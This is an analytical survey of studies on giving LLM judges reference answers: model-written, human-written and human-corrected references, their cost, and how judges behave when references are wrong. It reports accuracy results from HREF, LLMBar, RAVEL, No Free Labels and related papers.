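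This is what we would expect if the reference works mainly by reminding the judge which question to consider. The reminder helps less when the wrong output addresses the right question but is unhelpful. Inconsistency doesn't explain the gain on Neighbor, because four of the six judges were also right in both orders more often. LLaMA-2-70B, for instance, went from about 13% to 19%.

On the easier Natural pairs, a weak judge can become less accurate when it uses a reference it wrote itself. LLaMA-2-70B fell from 80.5% to 76.5% and Falcon-180B from 74.0% to 68.0%, while GPT-4 and the later ChatGPT stayed the same.

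### The retest with eleven open judges

Shi and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2026 with the eleven open models they also tested with GPT-4o's references. They used Zeng and colleagues' prompt for both kinds of reference, so the second and third rows of this table differ only in which model wrote the references.

| Reference | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
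| None | 83.1% | 61.7% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| Judge's own | 84.6% | 66.7% | 73.5% | 69.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's | 85.5% | 66.3% | 74.5% | 70.7% | 72.8% | 74.0% |
| Judge's own, with questions | 85.5% | 67.4% | 75.0% | 70.5% | 74.4% | 74.6% |

The judge's own reference raised accuracy on the Adversarial pairs by 5.0 points but hardly helped elsewhere, and accuracy on MT-Bench and InstruSum fell slightly. Chain-of-thought lowered average accuracy on the Adversarial pairs to 60.1%, but it raised the two largest judges' accuracy there from 73.5% to 77.1%, almost as high as with their own references (77.5%). So reasoning about the outputs first doesn't always lead a judge to favour the more polished one, and it may help a capable judge.

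The baseline prompt might lack the rules, which could then account for much of the 5.0-point gain. The paper doesn't print the prompt, but it calls the baseline "vanilla", which was Zeng and colleagues' name for their prompt without rules.

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, makes this unlikely. It compared 15 ways of prompting a judge on 25 open models, and it describes its base prompt as the one by Zeng and colleagues with rules on output format and bias. With this prompt, the average accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B is the same as in the 2026 baseline on all four datasets that the two papers share, so the prompt is almost certainly the same. GPT-4 scored 79.3% with it on the Adversarial pairs, much closer to its original result with the rules (80.8%) than without them (73.1%). The baseline therefore very probably has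 the rules, and the gain can be credited to the reference.

### Why GPT-4o's references were no better

On the Adversarial pairs, the judges scored 66.7% with their own references and 66.3% with GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o has far more knowledge than a model with 7 billion parameters. This difference could be due to chance, but a clear advantage for GPT-4o's references would have been visible. Even the six smallest judges, which had the most to gain from GPT-4o's references, scored 62.1% with their own and 61.1% with GPT-4o's.

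The likely reason is that many of these pairs don't require much knowledge. The judge needs an example of the right kind of answer to see that an output explains the wrong idiom, or gives a formula when the instruction calls for a number. A small model can often write such an example, even if it gets some of the details wrong. GPT-4o's references did 0.4 to 1.2 points better on the other four datasets, where knowledge may matter more.

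The prompt's lack of guidance may also have kept the judges from fully using the better references. With RefEval and GPT-4o's references, the same judges reached 74.9% on the Adversarial pairs. It is not known how well they would do with RefEval and their own references.

The nearest evidence comes from another test by Shi and colleagues, which used RefEval with references from weaker writers. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the judge, average accuracy over four datasets was 71.0% without a reference, 73.1% with references from Tulu-2-7B and 73.5% with GPT-4o's. Tulu-2-7B did little better than guessing as a judge when Liu and colleagues tested it, but its references helped Qwen-2.5-7B nearly as much as GPT-4o's did. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, Tulu-2-7B's references made almost no difference (83.4% against 83.2%), while GPT-4o's raised accuracy to 85.6%. A stronger judge seems to need references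 from a better writer, although this is based on only two judges.

### GPT-4o with its own reference

Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge with Zeng and colleagues' prompt. Using a reference it had written itself raised its accuracy on the Adversarial pairs, which contain misleading outputs, from 84.5% to 85.3%, but lowered its average across the five datasets from 86.9% to 86.3%.

GPT-4o was more accurate with RefEval than with Ref-Free, the version without a reference, but it isn't clear by how much. On the Adversarial pairs, its accuracy with RefEval is 88.9% in the table of results for all five datasets, but 86.8% in a later table that compares its references with human-edited ones. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Both tables give 85.4% for Ref-Free, so the gain is either 3.5 or 1.4 points. The average gain over the five datasets is 0.8 points with the higher figure and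 0.3 with the lower one.

On HREF, GPT-4o was 2.1 points less accurate with RefEval than with Ref-Free (90.7% against 92.8%), or about seven of the 355 pairs. The reference may have caused GPT-4o to misjudge some pairs. But GPT-4o also scored 90.7% with the older baseline prompt, which, like Ref-Free, has no reference. Ref-Free may suit GPT-4o unusually well on this dataset, in which case the drop is weak evidence about the effect of the reference.

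### Answering well and judging well

If a judge relies on its own answer, its verdicts should depend on how good that answer is. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 judges on 21 tasks, including multiple-choice questions, maths problems and dialogues with human preference labels. Each judge first answered the questions itself, then marked answers from three less capable models, one at a time, as correct or incorrect.

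Across whole datasets, the models that answered better also tended to judge better. But a stronger model may do better at everything, so Lin and colleagues also checked whether a judge was more reliable on the individual questions it had answered correctly.

One complication is that the judges were lenient. On average, they marked more answers as correct than really were, by between 11 and 22 percentage points depending on the judge. A lenient judge will usually be right about a correct answer, whether or not it could have answered the question itself. Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the effect of whether the answer was correct. Let *G* be 1 if the judge answered the question correctly and 0 otherwise, *J* be 1 if it judged the other model's answer correctly, and *A* be 1 if that answer was correct. With *r* for the ordinary correlation between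 two of these variables, the partial correlation between *G* and *J* is

[*r*(*G*,*J*) − *r*(*G*,*A*) × *r*(*J*,*A*)] / √([1 − *r*(*G*,*A*)²] × [1 − *r*(*J*,*A*)²])

With chain-of-thought, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 judge-dataset combinations in the main results, and never above 0.5. A judge's correct answer to a question was therefore only weak evidence that it would judge another answer to that question correctly.

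Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. They still instructed the judge to solve the question step by step and then compare its result with both the reference and the answer under evaluation. The partial correlation rose in all 33 cases, by about 0.35 on average, and was now above 0.5 in 22.

| Dataset | Range over 11 judges, chain-of-thought | Range with own reference |
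|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.06 to 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.69 |
| MMLU Pro (multiple choice) | 0.13 to 0.29 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| MT-Bench Writing | 0.12 to 0.46 | 0.42 to 0.93 |

Judgments can become less accurate even as the correlation between answering and judging correctly gets stronger. Suppose a judge answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Without a reference, it judges another model's answer correctly on 48 of those 60 questions and on 28 of the other 40, for an accuracy of 76%. With its own answers as references, it judges correctly on 57 of the 60 but only 10 of the 40, because it now tends to reject answers that differ from its own wrong ones. The ordinary correlation rises from about 0.11 to 0.73, while accuracy falls to 67%.

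On MMLU Pro, Lin and colleagues measured judging performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct answers that the judge recognised. A self-generated reference gave a better F1 score than chain-of-thought only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets, and they warn that a judge may reject a correct answer because it differs from the judge's own wrong answer.

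Because of the stronger correlation, a developer who plans to use self-generated references can choose a judge by how well it answers questions of the same kind, which is easier to test than how well it judges. This works best when questions have definite answers. It is harder with an instruction such as "write a poem about autumn", which has no answer key to test the judge against. Lin and colleagues also leave open whether their results apply to pairwise comparison.

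Testing the method on the intended judge is therefore still worthwhile. Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of judges stayed much the same across prompting methods, but the best method depended on the judge. PrePair, for example, had the highest average over the 25 models but came seventh when they compared the methods using the judge that suited each one best.

This matters especially for recent models, since none of the judges in these experiments is newer than mid-2025. Many newer models reason at length before they reply and might work out their own answer without being told to. But in an ordinary judging prompt they would do so after seeing both outputs, as GPT-4 did when it failed at base-9 sums. A fair test would have such a model judge the same pairs with and without an answer it had written beforehand, and count how often it picks the better output in both orders of presentation.

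## References written or corrected by people

A person who writes a reference may have knowledge that the judge lacks, or can look it up. If a chemist supplies the right boiling point, the judge only has to compare it with the two outputs. This works only if the judge follows the reference, and *Judging Against the Reference* found that judges often relied on their prior knowledge when the reference contradicted it.

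A person also reads the instruction independently of the judge. Language models learn from much the same text, so a judge and the model that wrote its reference may misread an instruction in the same way. With LLMBar's nickname instruction, for instance, a person might notice that the user gave no details and write a reference that asks for some.

### How HREF collected its data

In December 2024, Lyu, Wang and colleagues published *HREF*, the first large test of human-written references. They started with 438 instructions covering 11 types of task, each with a human-written response. For eight general tasks, such as brainstorming and rewriting, they took the instructions and responses from No Robots, an existing human-written dataset. For the other three, which were about scientific texts, they hired experts to write both.

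They then sampled four outputs per instruction from a pool of 32 models and paired each with an output from Llama-3.1-405B. Two of the four were longer than the Llama output and two were shorter, so generally preferring long or short text would help a judge little. This produced 1,752 pairs.

Sixteen people who had passed a qualification test compared the outputs. Each pair received four annotations, and annotators could declare a tie. They saw the instruction and the two outputs but not the human-written response. If they had seen it, a judge given the same response might have agreed with them more often for that reason alone.

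Lyu and colleagues measured leave-one-out agreement. Leaving out each of the four annotations in turn gives four groups of three, and the judge's score is the share of groups whose most common answer matches its verdict. If three annotators choose output A and one chooses B, a judge that chooses A scores 100%. To get a comparable score for people, each annotator's answer is compared with the most common answer among the other three. In this example, the three who chose A match and the fourth doesn't, so people score 75%. When the annotators split two against two, a judge that picks either output scores 50%, but people score zero because each annotator disagrees with two of the other three.

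People scored 67.0% overall, but if we ignore ties, a judge that always sided with the majority would score between 84% and 95%, depending on how often the annotators split evenly. So Llama-3.1-70B's score of 67.9% with human-written references, though slightly higher than people's, doesn't make it a better judge than a person.

### Agreement by judge and task

Each cell for a judge shows its percentage agreement with people, first without the human-written response and then with it. The paper lists the smallest judge as a 7B model, but the Llama-3.1 series has an 8B model and no 7B model.

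| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 60.0 → 60.1 | 65.5 → 65.5 | 59.9 → 56.5 | 65.3 → 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Open question answering | 49.1 → 53.3 | 57.1 → 58.8 | 55.5 → 53.1 | 58.5 → 55.3 | 59.5 |
| Closed question answering | 54.8 → 63.1 | 63.6 → 67.8 | 49.5 → 47.2 | 64.8 → 73.0 | 71.9 |
| Extraction | 67.8 → 69.3 | 72.5 → 75.6 | 64.8 → 65.8 | 69.7 → 75.6 | 73.8 |
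| Generation | 66.6 → 65.6 | 63.9 → 63.1 | 56.1 → 53.1 | 64.1 → 70.3 | 66.3 |
| Rewriting | 68.6 → 70.1 | 72.5 → 72.5 | 64.3 → 63.0 | 73.4 → 75.4 | 69.9 |
| Summarization | 53.3 → 59.0 | 61.9 → 64.4 | 57.5 → 54.3 | 68.0 → 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Classification | 52.1 → 57.5 | 62.5 → 68.1 | 57.8 → 55.5 | 66.0 → 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Fact checking | 56.3 → 59.8 | 61.5 → 64.3 | 63.8 → 68.5 | 69.0 → 64.0 | 71.0 |
| Multi-document synthesis | 60.0 → 64.8 | 64.5 → 62.5 | 56.3 → 52.5 | 63.5 → 66.0 | 62.8 |
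| Numerical reasoning | 69.0 → 72.3 | 69.8 → 70.5 | 64.5 → 63.8 | 66.8 → 73.8 | 74.3 |
| All | 59.4 → 62.6 | 64.8 → 66.4 | 58.7 → 56.8 | 66.2 → 67.9 | 67.0 |

The human-written response raised overall agreement by 3.2 points for GPT-4 and by a little under two points for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.1-70B, but lowered it by 1.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a judge must be capable enough to use such a response properly. The prompt probably matters too, since Llama-3.1-8B gained a good deal from GPT-4o's references when it was given RefEval's clearer instructions.

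With the reference, the three larger judges all improved on closed question answering, extraction, classification and numerical reasoning. These tasks usually have a short answer that a judge can check against the reference. On closed questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 64.8% without the reference and 73.0% with it. Always choosing the shorter output scored 65.6%.

Results were mixed on open-ended tasks. The reference lowered Llama-3.1-70B's agreement on brainstorming, open questions, summarization and fact checking. The first three are among the four tasks on which people agreed least with one another, which would make sense if one person's response is only one of many good ones. But the reference helped both GPT-4 models on three of these four tasks, and people agreed fairly well on fact checking. Each task has only about 160 pairs on average, so a difference of two points is about three pairs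 and could easily be chance.

### Human-written and model-written references

Lyu and colleagues repeated the test using GPT-4 Turbo's responses as references instead of the human-written ones. All four judges agreed with people more often when the reference was human-written, though Llama-3.1-8B did best with no reference at all.

By contrast, two automatic metrics agreed with people more often when GPT-4 Turbo had written the reference. Both metrics choose the output more similar to the reference. One was ROUGE, and the other compared the meaning of the texts using vectors from RoBERTa-Large, an embedding model. Lyu and colleagues point out that model-written texts resemble one another in syntax and style, which probably biases these metrics.

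That explains why the similarity scores changed, but not why the metrics ranked the better output higher more often. Perhaps the stronger model's output in a pair tends to resemble GPT-4 Turbo's in wording, and people tend to prefer it. A metric that measures this resemblance would then rank the right output higher for a superficial reason. A human-written reference may differ in wording from both outputs, which would give the metric less basis for ranking them. A language model can compare what the texts do even when their wording differs. So a reference that works well for a similarity metric may not be the best one for a judge.

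The metrics were still fairly good with human-written references. ROUGE reached 60.3% overall and RoBERTa-Large 62.5%, while GPT-4 judging without a reference reached 59.4%.

Lyu and colleagues also had the judges compare each model's output directly with the human-written response. All the judges strongly favoured the models' outputs, probably because of their style, even though most judges had agreed better with people when given the same human-written responses as context. Direct comparison is also a poor way to rank two models if both usually beat the human-written response, because it then does little to show which output is better. However, the experiment doesn't prove that the judges were wrong to prefer the models' outputs, since the annotators never compared those outputs with the human-written responses.

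For the final benchmark, which has 4,258 instructions, Lyu and colleagues chose a method for each task, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge:

- **The human-written response as context:** closed question answering, extraction, generation, rewriting, classification, multi-document synthesis and numerical reasoning.
- **Similarity to the human-written response, measured with RoBERTa-Large:** open question answering and fact checking.
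- **No reference:** brainstorming and summarization.

This combination agreed with people 69.4% of the time, compared with 67.9% when the judge used the reference for every task. But the researchers chose the best method for each task using the same pairs they used to measure the result, so some of the 1.5-point gain probably comes from picking methods that scored well partly by chance. The choices also depend on the judge. GPT-4, for instance, did better on summarization with the reference than without it.

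### Professional writing as a reference

A newer study, *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger benefit. Its benchmark contains 1,258 writing tasks from professional fiction, essays, reports and contracts. Human annotators and a language model worked backwards from each finished text to an instruction it could answer, and the original text then served as the reference.

Thirty-six people with writing backgrounds rated model outputs for 200 of the instructions as a test of the judging method. The test measured how often the judge's scores favoured the same output as the human ratings, first with the reference in the prompt and then without it.

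| Task | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing passage | 88% | 72% |
| Expand an outline | 88% | 64% |
| Revise a draft | 90% | 64% |
| Write a full text from a short instruction | 92% | 56% |

Removing the rubric, a list of grading criteria, led to a drop of only 10 to 20 points. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests about 50 comparisons per task, but drops of this size would still be hard to attribute to chance.

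The drops are much larger than those in HREF, for several possible reasons. Some references contain information that the instruction leaves out. In the revision task, for example, experts wrote the instructions by comparing a model's draft with the professional text, so the reference shows what they had in mind. The judge also scores each output separately, and the reference may give it a standard for using the scale. Finally, Feng and colleagues designed the full prompt to include a reference, so removing it may not produce the best reference-free prompt. The human ratings cover general writing quality, so the results may not fully apply to instruction following.

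A human-written reference can also worsen a judge's performance when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, 2026) had judges look for factual errors in news summaries. Showing the judge the original article increased its precision, the share of reported errors that were real. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that increase. The reference alone was no better than neither text, with balanced accuracy of 0.552 and 0.565 respectively. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of correct ones it leaves alone, and chance is 0.5.

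A reference summary leaves out most of the article, so a judge may mistake a true statement for an error because the reference doesn't mention it. The reference did help on questions with a single answer. It can also help a judge assess aspects of a summary other than factual accuracy. GPT-4o's references improved judgments on InstruSum, perhaps because they showed the length and focus each request called for.

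### Correcting a model's draft

Having a person correct a model's draft takes less work than writing a reference from scratch. Shi and colleagues tried this on the 319 Adversarial pairs from LLMBar. They randomly selected 23 pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged when using its own references. One author, an expert in language processing, then revised those references. The reviser saw only the instructions and GPT-4o's drafts, not the two outputs or the human label, and so couldn't tailor the reference to the right verdict. The other 296 references were left unchanged.

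| Prompt and references | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ref-Free, none | 85.4% | 85.3% | 71.0% | 80.3% |
| RefMatch, GPT-4o's | 84.2% | 86.1% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| RefMatch, 23 edited | 85.9% | 88.2% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| RefEval, GPT-4o's | 86.8% | 86.7% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| RefEval, 23 edited | 88.4% | 88.6% | 81.8% | 84.6% |

The edited references raised accuracy for all four judges with both prompts. With RefEval, the gains were 1.6 to 1.9 points, or five or six pairs. With RefMatch, Llama-3.1-70B gained the most, at 4.0 points, or about 13 pairs. A faulty reference is likely to do more damage with RefMatch, because the verdict depends on similarity to the reference.

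GPT-4o's gain is hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues edited references only for pairs that it had judged incorrectly. Its score on a pair that it got wrong in both presentation orders could therefore only stay the same or rise. Some of the incorrect verdicts might also have changed with any new reference, even one that was no better. Rewording the same 23 references without correcting them would be a useful control. The gain is also smaller than the difference between the paper's two figures for GPT-4o with its unedited references.

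The other three judges' scores are better evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not choose the pairs based on those judges' mistakes, and the scores could have fallen. But the judges probably find many of the same pairs difficult, and they all used the same 23 revisions by one person. The experiment therefore suggests that correcting references for difficult pairs helps, but it doesn't show how much editing randomly chosen references would help.

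GPT-4o gained the equivalent of about five pairs from 23 edits. If it had been wrong in both orders on all 23 pairs, it was still wrong on about 18 after the corrections. Some of GPT-4o's drafts may have been good already, since the researchers selected pairs that were judged wrongly, not pairs with bad references. In other cases, the judge may not have used the correction, or the label may be debatable.

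Finding the references that need editing is also difficult. Shi and colleagues used human labels to identify GPT-4o's mistakes, but a developer who had those labels for every pair wouldn't need a judge. An editor could start with pairs on which two judges disagree, or on which one judge changes its verdict when the order of the outputs is reversed. This would miss pairs on which all the judges confidently make the same mistake.

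### Cost, disagreement and incomplete references

Human-written references are far more expensive than model-written ones. The HREF annotators earned $16 an hour and took about three minutes per annotation, so the 7,008 annotations cost roughly $5,600 in wages. Writing a response usually takes longer than choosing between two. If it took 15 minutes at the same wage, each reference would cost $4, and the 4,258 in the full benchmark would cost about $17,000, or more if experts wrote them.

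For a benchmark, this may be worth the cost, because the same references are used for every model tested later. Lyu and colleagues had already evaluated 37 models when they published. The cost is harder to justify for training data. At 4 dollars each, references for the 60,000 instructions that Shi and colleagues used would cost 240,000 dollars, while DeepSeek-V3's would cost about 40 dollars. A developer could instead pay people to correct a small share of the model-written references, chosen from the tasks where mistakes matter most.

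Two people may also write different references for the same instruction. HREF has only one human-written response for each instruction, so it can't show how much the verdicts depend on the writer. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, offers some indirect evidence from grading. Two experts marked whether answers to 101 tasks met each item in a list of criteria. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts was similar, at 0.605. Experts who disagree on whether an answer meets a requirement could easily write references that treat that requirement differently. This matters less for an arithmetic problem than for a business plan, where both writers may be right and a judge with only one reference may penalise the other approach.

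People also overlook requirements. If a careful writer meets each of an instruction's six requirements 95% of the time, independently, only about 74% of the references will meet all six. Such mistakes are harmful with the HREF prompt because it directs the judge to consult the human-written response especially when the instruction asks for a particular word count or format. If the limit is 100 words and that response has 130, the judge may accept an output that also exceeds the limit.

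Writing the instruction from a finished text, as Feng and colleagues did, reduces this risk because every requirement is drawn from the text. But in blind comparisons with outputs from three models, a model's output beat the professionally written text in 10.5% of cases, and Feng and colleagues used that output as the reference instead. When the instruction already exists, a program can check the reference's length and format before it goes to the judge, and a second person can check the remaining requirements one at a time.

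## What happens when the reference is wrong

Bad references can go unnoticed even in widely used benchmarks. MT-Bench supplies GPT-4's answers as references for its maths and reasoning questions, and judges see them by default. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked these references by hand and found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 made a sign error, got an area of 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. A judge that relied on this reference would mark the correct answer, 3, as wrong.

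### A wrong fact, a missed requirement or a different task

In the bridge example, the instruction was to suggest a question a journalist could ask about the new bridge. Output A is a question about when lorries will be able to cross, and Output B is a paragraph praising the bridge.

Suppose the reference is "Why did the bridge cost 90 million euros?" when the bridge cost 80 million. The error would do little harm, because the reference is still a question. The judge might even count Output B's correct figure as a mistake and reach the right verdict for a bad reason. But the answer to LLMBar's cube instruction is a number, so a wrong number in the reference could decide the verdict.

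A reference can also fail to meet a requirement. If the instruction had limited the question to eight words, the original reference, "How much did the new bridge cost, and who paid for it?", would be too long at twelve. It would still help the judge see that Output B is not a question. But it could mislead a judge choosing between Output A, which has seven words, and another question that is over the limit.

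The most harmful mistake in this example is to answer a different task. Suppose the writer of the reference thinks the instruction is to tell a journalist about the bridge:

- **Reference:** The new bridge opened in May after four years of work. It links the port with the northern suburbs, and its white towers are visible from most of the city.

Using this paragraph as the reference favours Output B, even if every fact in it is correct. RefEval's rules on matching the reference and avoiding extra content counted against Output B when the reference was a question, but now Output B has the same form and about the same length as the reference, while Output A looks incomplete. RefEval also requires outputs to follow the instruction precisely, which still favours Output A, so the judge could choose either one.

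A judge needs knowledge to spot a factual error in the reference, but it can find the other two faults by comparing the reference with the instruction. However, the judges that most need a reference are those that overlook the instruction, so they are probably also the least likely to notice those two faults.

*JudgeLM* (2023), which fine-tunes language models as judges, presents the influence of references as an advantage because, once a judge has learned to use them, a developer can change its preferences by changing the references, without further training. A reference for the wrong task could also make the judge prefer the wrong kind of output.

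### When the judge doesn't know the answer either

Krumdick and colleagues tested how much a judge depends on being able to answer the question itself. They corrected the faulty MT-Bench references and added 160 business and finance questions with human-written references. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with finance degrees each labelled all 1,200 responses, counting a response as incorrect if it contained any mistake. Removing the ambiguous cases left 1,036 responses for judges to mark one at a time, and 604 pairs with one correct and one incorrect response.

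Five of the six models also served as judges, with no reference, with an answer they had generated themselves, or with the human-written reference. The table shows four judges' agreement with the analysts on single responses, measured by kappa (0 is chance). Each cell gives the kappa values for the three conditions in the order above.

| Judge | All questions | Questions the judge answered correctly | Questions it answered incorrectly |
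|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.21 / 0.24 / 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 / 0.53 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.21 / 0.34 / 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 / 0.47 / 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.07 / 0.12 / 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.63 | 0.23 / 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.59 |

Without a reference, three of the four judges agreed with the analysts much less on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. References written by the judges did little to narrow this gap, while human-written references raised agreement on those questions to between 0.57 and 0.72. The gap was even larger when GPT-4o compared pairs using its own references, with a kappa of 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it couldn't. A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge, as Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the analysts more often with high-quality references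 than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a judge's self-generated reference raises overall agreement only when the judge can already answer the question. The results for single responses are less clear. Llama 3.3 70B's agreement rose on the questions it had answered incorrectly and fell on the others, though the margins of error are wide (0.06 to 0.12 for most figures in the last two columns).

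The overall figures can also make a judge's own references look more useful than they are. Phi-4's agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.47 overall, but barely changed within either group of questions. One possible reason is that most responses to easy questions are correct and most responses to hard ones are incorrect. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that 80% of responses to the easy ones and 20% of responses to the hard ones are correct. A judge that only recognizes which questions are hard, and so accepts every response to the easy ones and rejects every response to the hard ones, has a kappa of 0 within each group but 0.6 overall.

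The benefit of human-written references may be somewhat overstated. Unlike the HREF annotators, the analysts saw the same references as the judge when they labelled the responses, so an error in a reference could mislead both. This probably didn't happen often, because the experts had verified each of the new references at least twice.

The study measures correctness, not how well responses follow instructions in general. A response can do exactly what a finance question asks and still be wrong because of one arithmetic error. The results therefore apply best to factual errors, and less well to missed requirements or answers to a different task.

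### When the judge knows better

*Judging Against the Reference* found that judges often don't accept a reference that contradicts what they learned in training, though *No Free Labels* might suggest that they do. To test this, the researchers replaced the correct references for about 3,450 short questions from four datasets with wrong ones. A random swap used an answer of the same type from another question, so a question about the number of University of California campuses might get 126 instead of 10. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5.

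Thirteen judges then marked two answers to each question, one true and one that matched the wrong reference. They had to mark each answer against the reference, so a judge that followed it fully would reject the true answer and accept the false one. The paper's "accuracy" measures agreement with the supplied reference, even when that reference is false. The next table shows how often some of the judges followed the wrong reference on one dataset, NQ-Open.

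| Judge | Random swap: true answer rejected | Random swap: false answer accepted | Plausible swap: true answer rejected | Plausible swap: false answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 26.8% | 96.6% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.8% | 50.3% | 93.9% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 98.7% | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 57.4% | 55.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.1% | 54.3% | 87.2% | 98.4% |
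| Qwen-3-30B | 88.7% | 50.6% | 83.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 83.6% | 98.2% | 93.8% | 99.3% |

GPT-4o relied only partly on the wrong references. It accepted 94.5% of the true answers with the correct references but only 8.3% with random ones, since the rest no longer matched the reference. But it also rejected most of the false answers that did match, presumably because its own knowledge contradicted them. These percentages imply that it rejected both answers on at least 65% of the questions. If GPT-4o had to choose between two answers it would reject, their order or style might decide the verdict.

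Other judges reacted differently. On the science questions in SciQ, with random swaps, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B accepted 92.7% of the false answers that matched the reference, but also 76% of the true ones, so it accepted both answers on at least two thirds of the questions. If asked to compare the two, it might also have little basis for choosing.

The researchers treat a judge's failure to follow the reference as the main problem, since the task was to mark answers against it. This makes sense if the reference is more up to date than the judge's knowledge. But if a developer wants true verdicts and some references are wrong, the judge is right to reject a false answer even if it matches the reference, and the harm comes from rejecting a true answer.

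Judges followed plausible errors much more often than random ones. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 54.3% of the false answers after a random swap and 98.4% after a plausible one. Mistakes in real references are usually plausible, so the random swaps probably overstate how well judges resist bad references in practice.

How closely a judge follows a reference also depends on the strength of its existing belief. Judges followed references about fast-changing facts more closely than those about facts that never change. They followed a wrong reference less closely when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. When the reference was a judge's own wrong answer, the judge applied it almost as consistently as the correct reference. This helps explain why a judge's own answer is a poor safeguard in *No Free Labels*, since a reference that repeats the judge's mistake doesn't conflict with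 what the judge already believes.

Larger models didn't consistently follow wrong references more closely than smaller ones, but some reasoning models followed them very closely. GPT-5 followed them more than 91% of the time for both kinds of answer, on all four datasets and with both kinds of swap. If other recent judges behave the same way, they will make good use of correct references but also reproduce the mistakes in wrong ones.

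Changing the prompt had mixed effects. On NQ-Open, telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the gap between its accuracy with correct and randomly swapped references from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason first widened the gap to 40.3 points. In one case, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote in its reasoning that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, and it rejected the answer that matched the reference. But with plausible swaps, reasoning reduced the gap from 13.0 to 8.1 points.

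These results are for short factual questions. When a reference misreads an instruction, it conflicts with text in the prompt, not with a fact the judge learned in training. A judge might spot that conflict more easily because it can read the instruction, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### References from weaker writers

When references are swapped, every reference is wrong. A developer is more likely to have references from a weaker model, only some of which are wrong. Shi and colleagues tested references from two such models with the RefEval prompt. The accuracies below are averages over four datasets. The row without a reference uses Ref-Free.

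| Reference writer | Llama-3.1-70B as judge | Qwen-2.5-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 83.4% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 85.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 73.5% |

Mistral-Nemo was one of the two weakest judges in the main experiment, but its references gave Llama-3.1-70B three quarters of the gain that GPT-4o's references did. A model can apparently write useful references even if it is bad at comparing outputs.

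The paper's text reports a larger gain for Llama-3.1-70B from Tulu-2-7B's references than its table does. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy with these references is 83.4%. The text compares this with a baseline of 80.3% without a reference, a gain of 3.1 points, but the table gives a baseline of 83.2%, a gain of only 0.2 points. Llama-3.1-70B's Ref-Free accuracy on the Adversarial pairs alone is also 80.3%, so the text probably compares an average over four datasets with the result for one of them. The 83.2% is the appropriate baseline because it covers the same four datasets as the 83.4%.

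A gain close to zero doesn't mean that bad references are harmless, because Tulu-2-7B's references may have corrected some verdicts and made about as many others wrong. Shi and colleagues don't report how many of the references were wrong, so we can't tell from the averages whether this happened.

They also repeated their training experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini instead of DeepSeek-V3. In this experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct imitates the references before it learns from a judge's preferences.

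| Reference writer | Training stage | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Judge without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Judge with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Imitation only | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Judge without references | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Judge with references | 44.4 | 58.3 |

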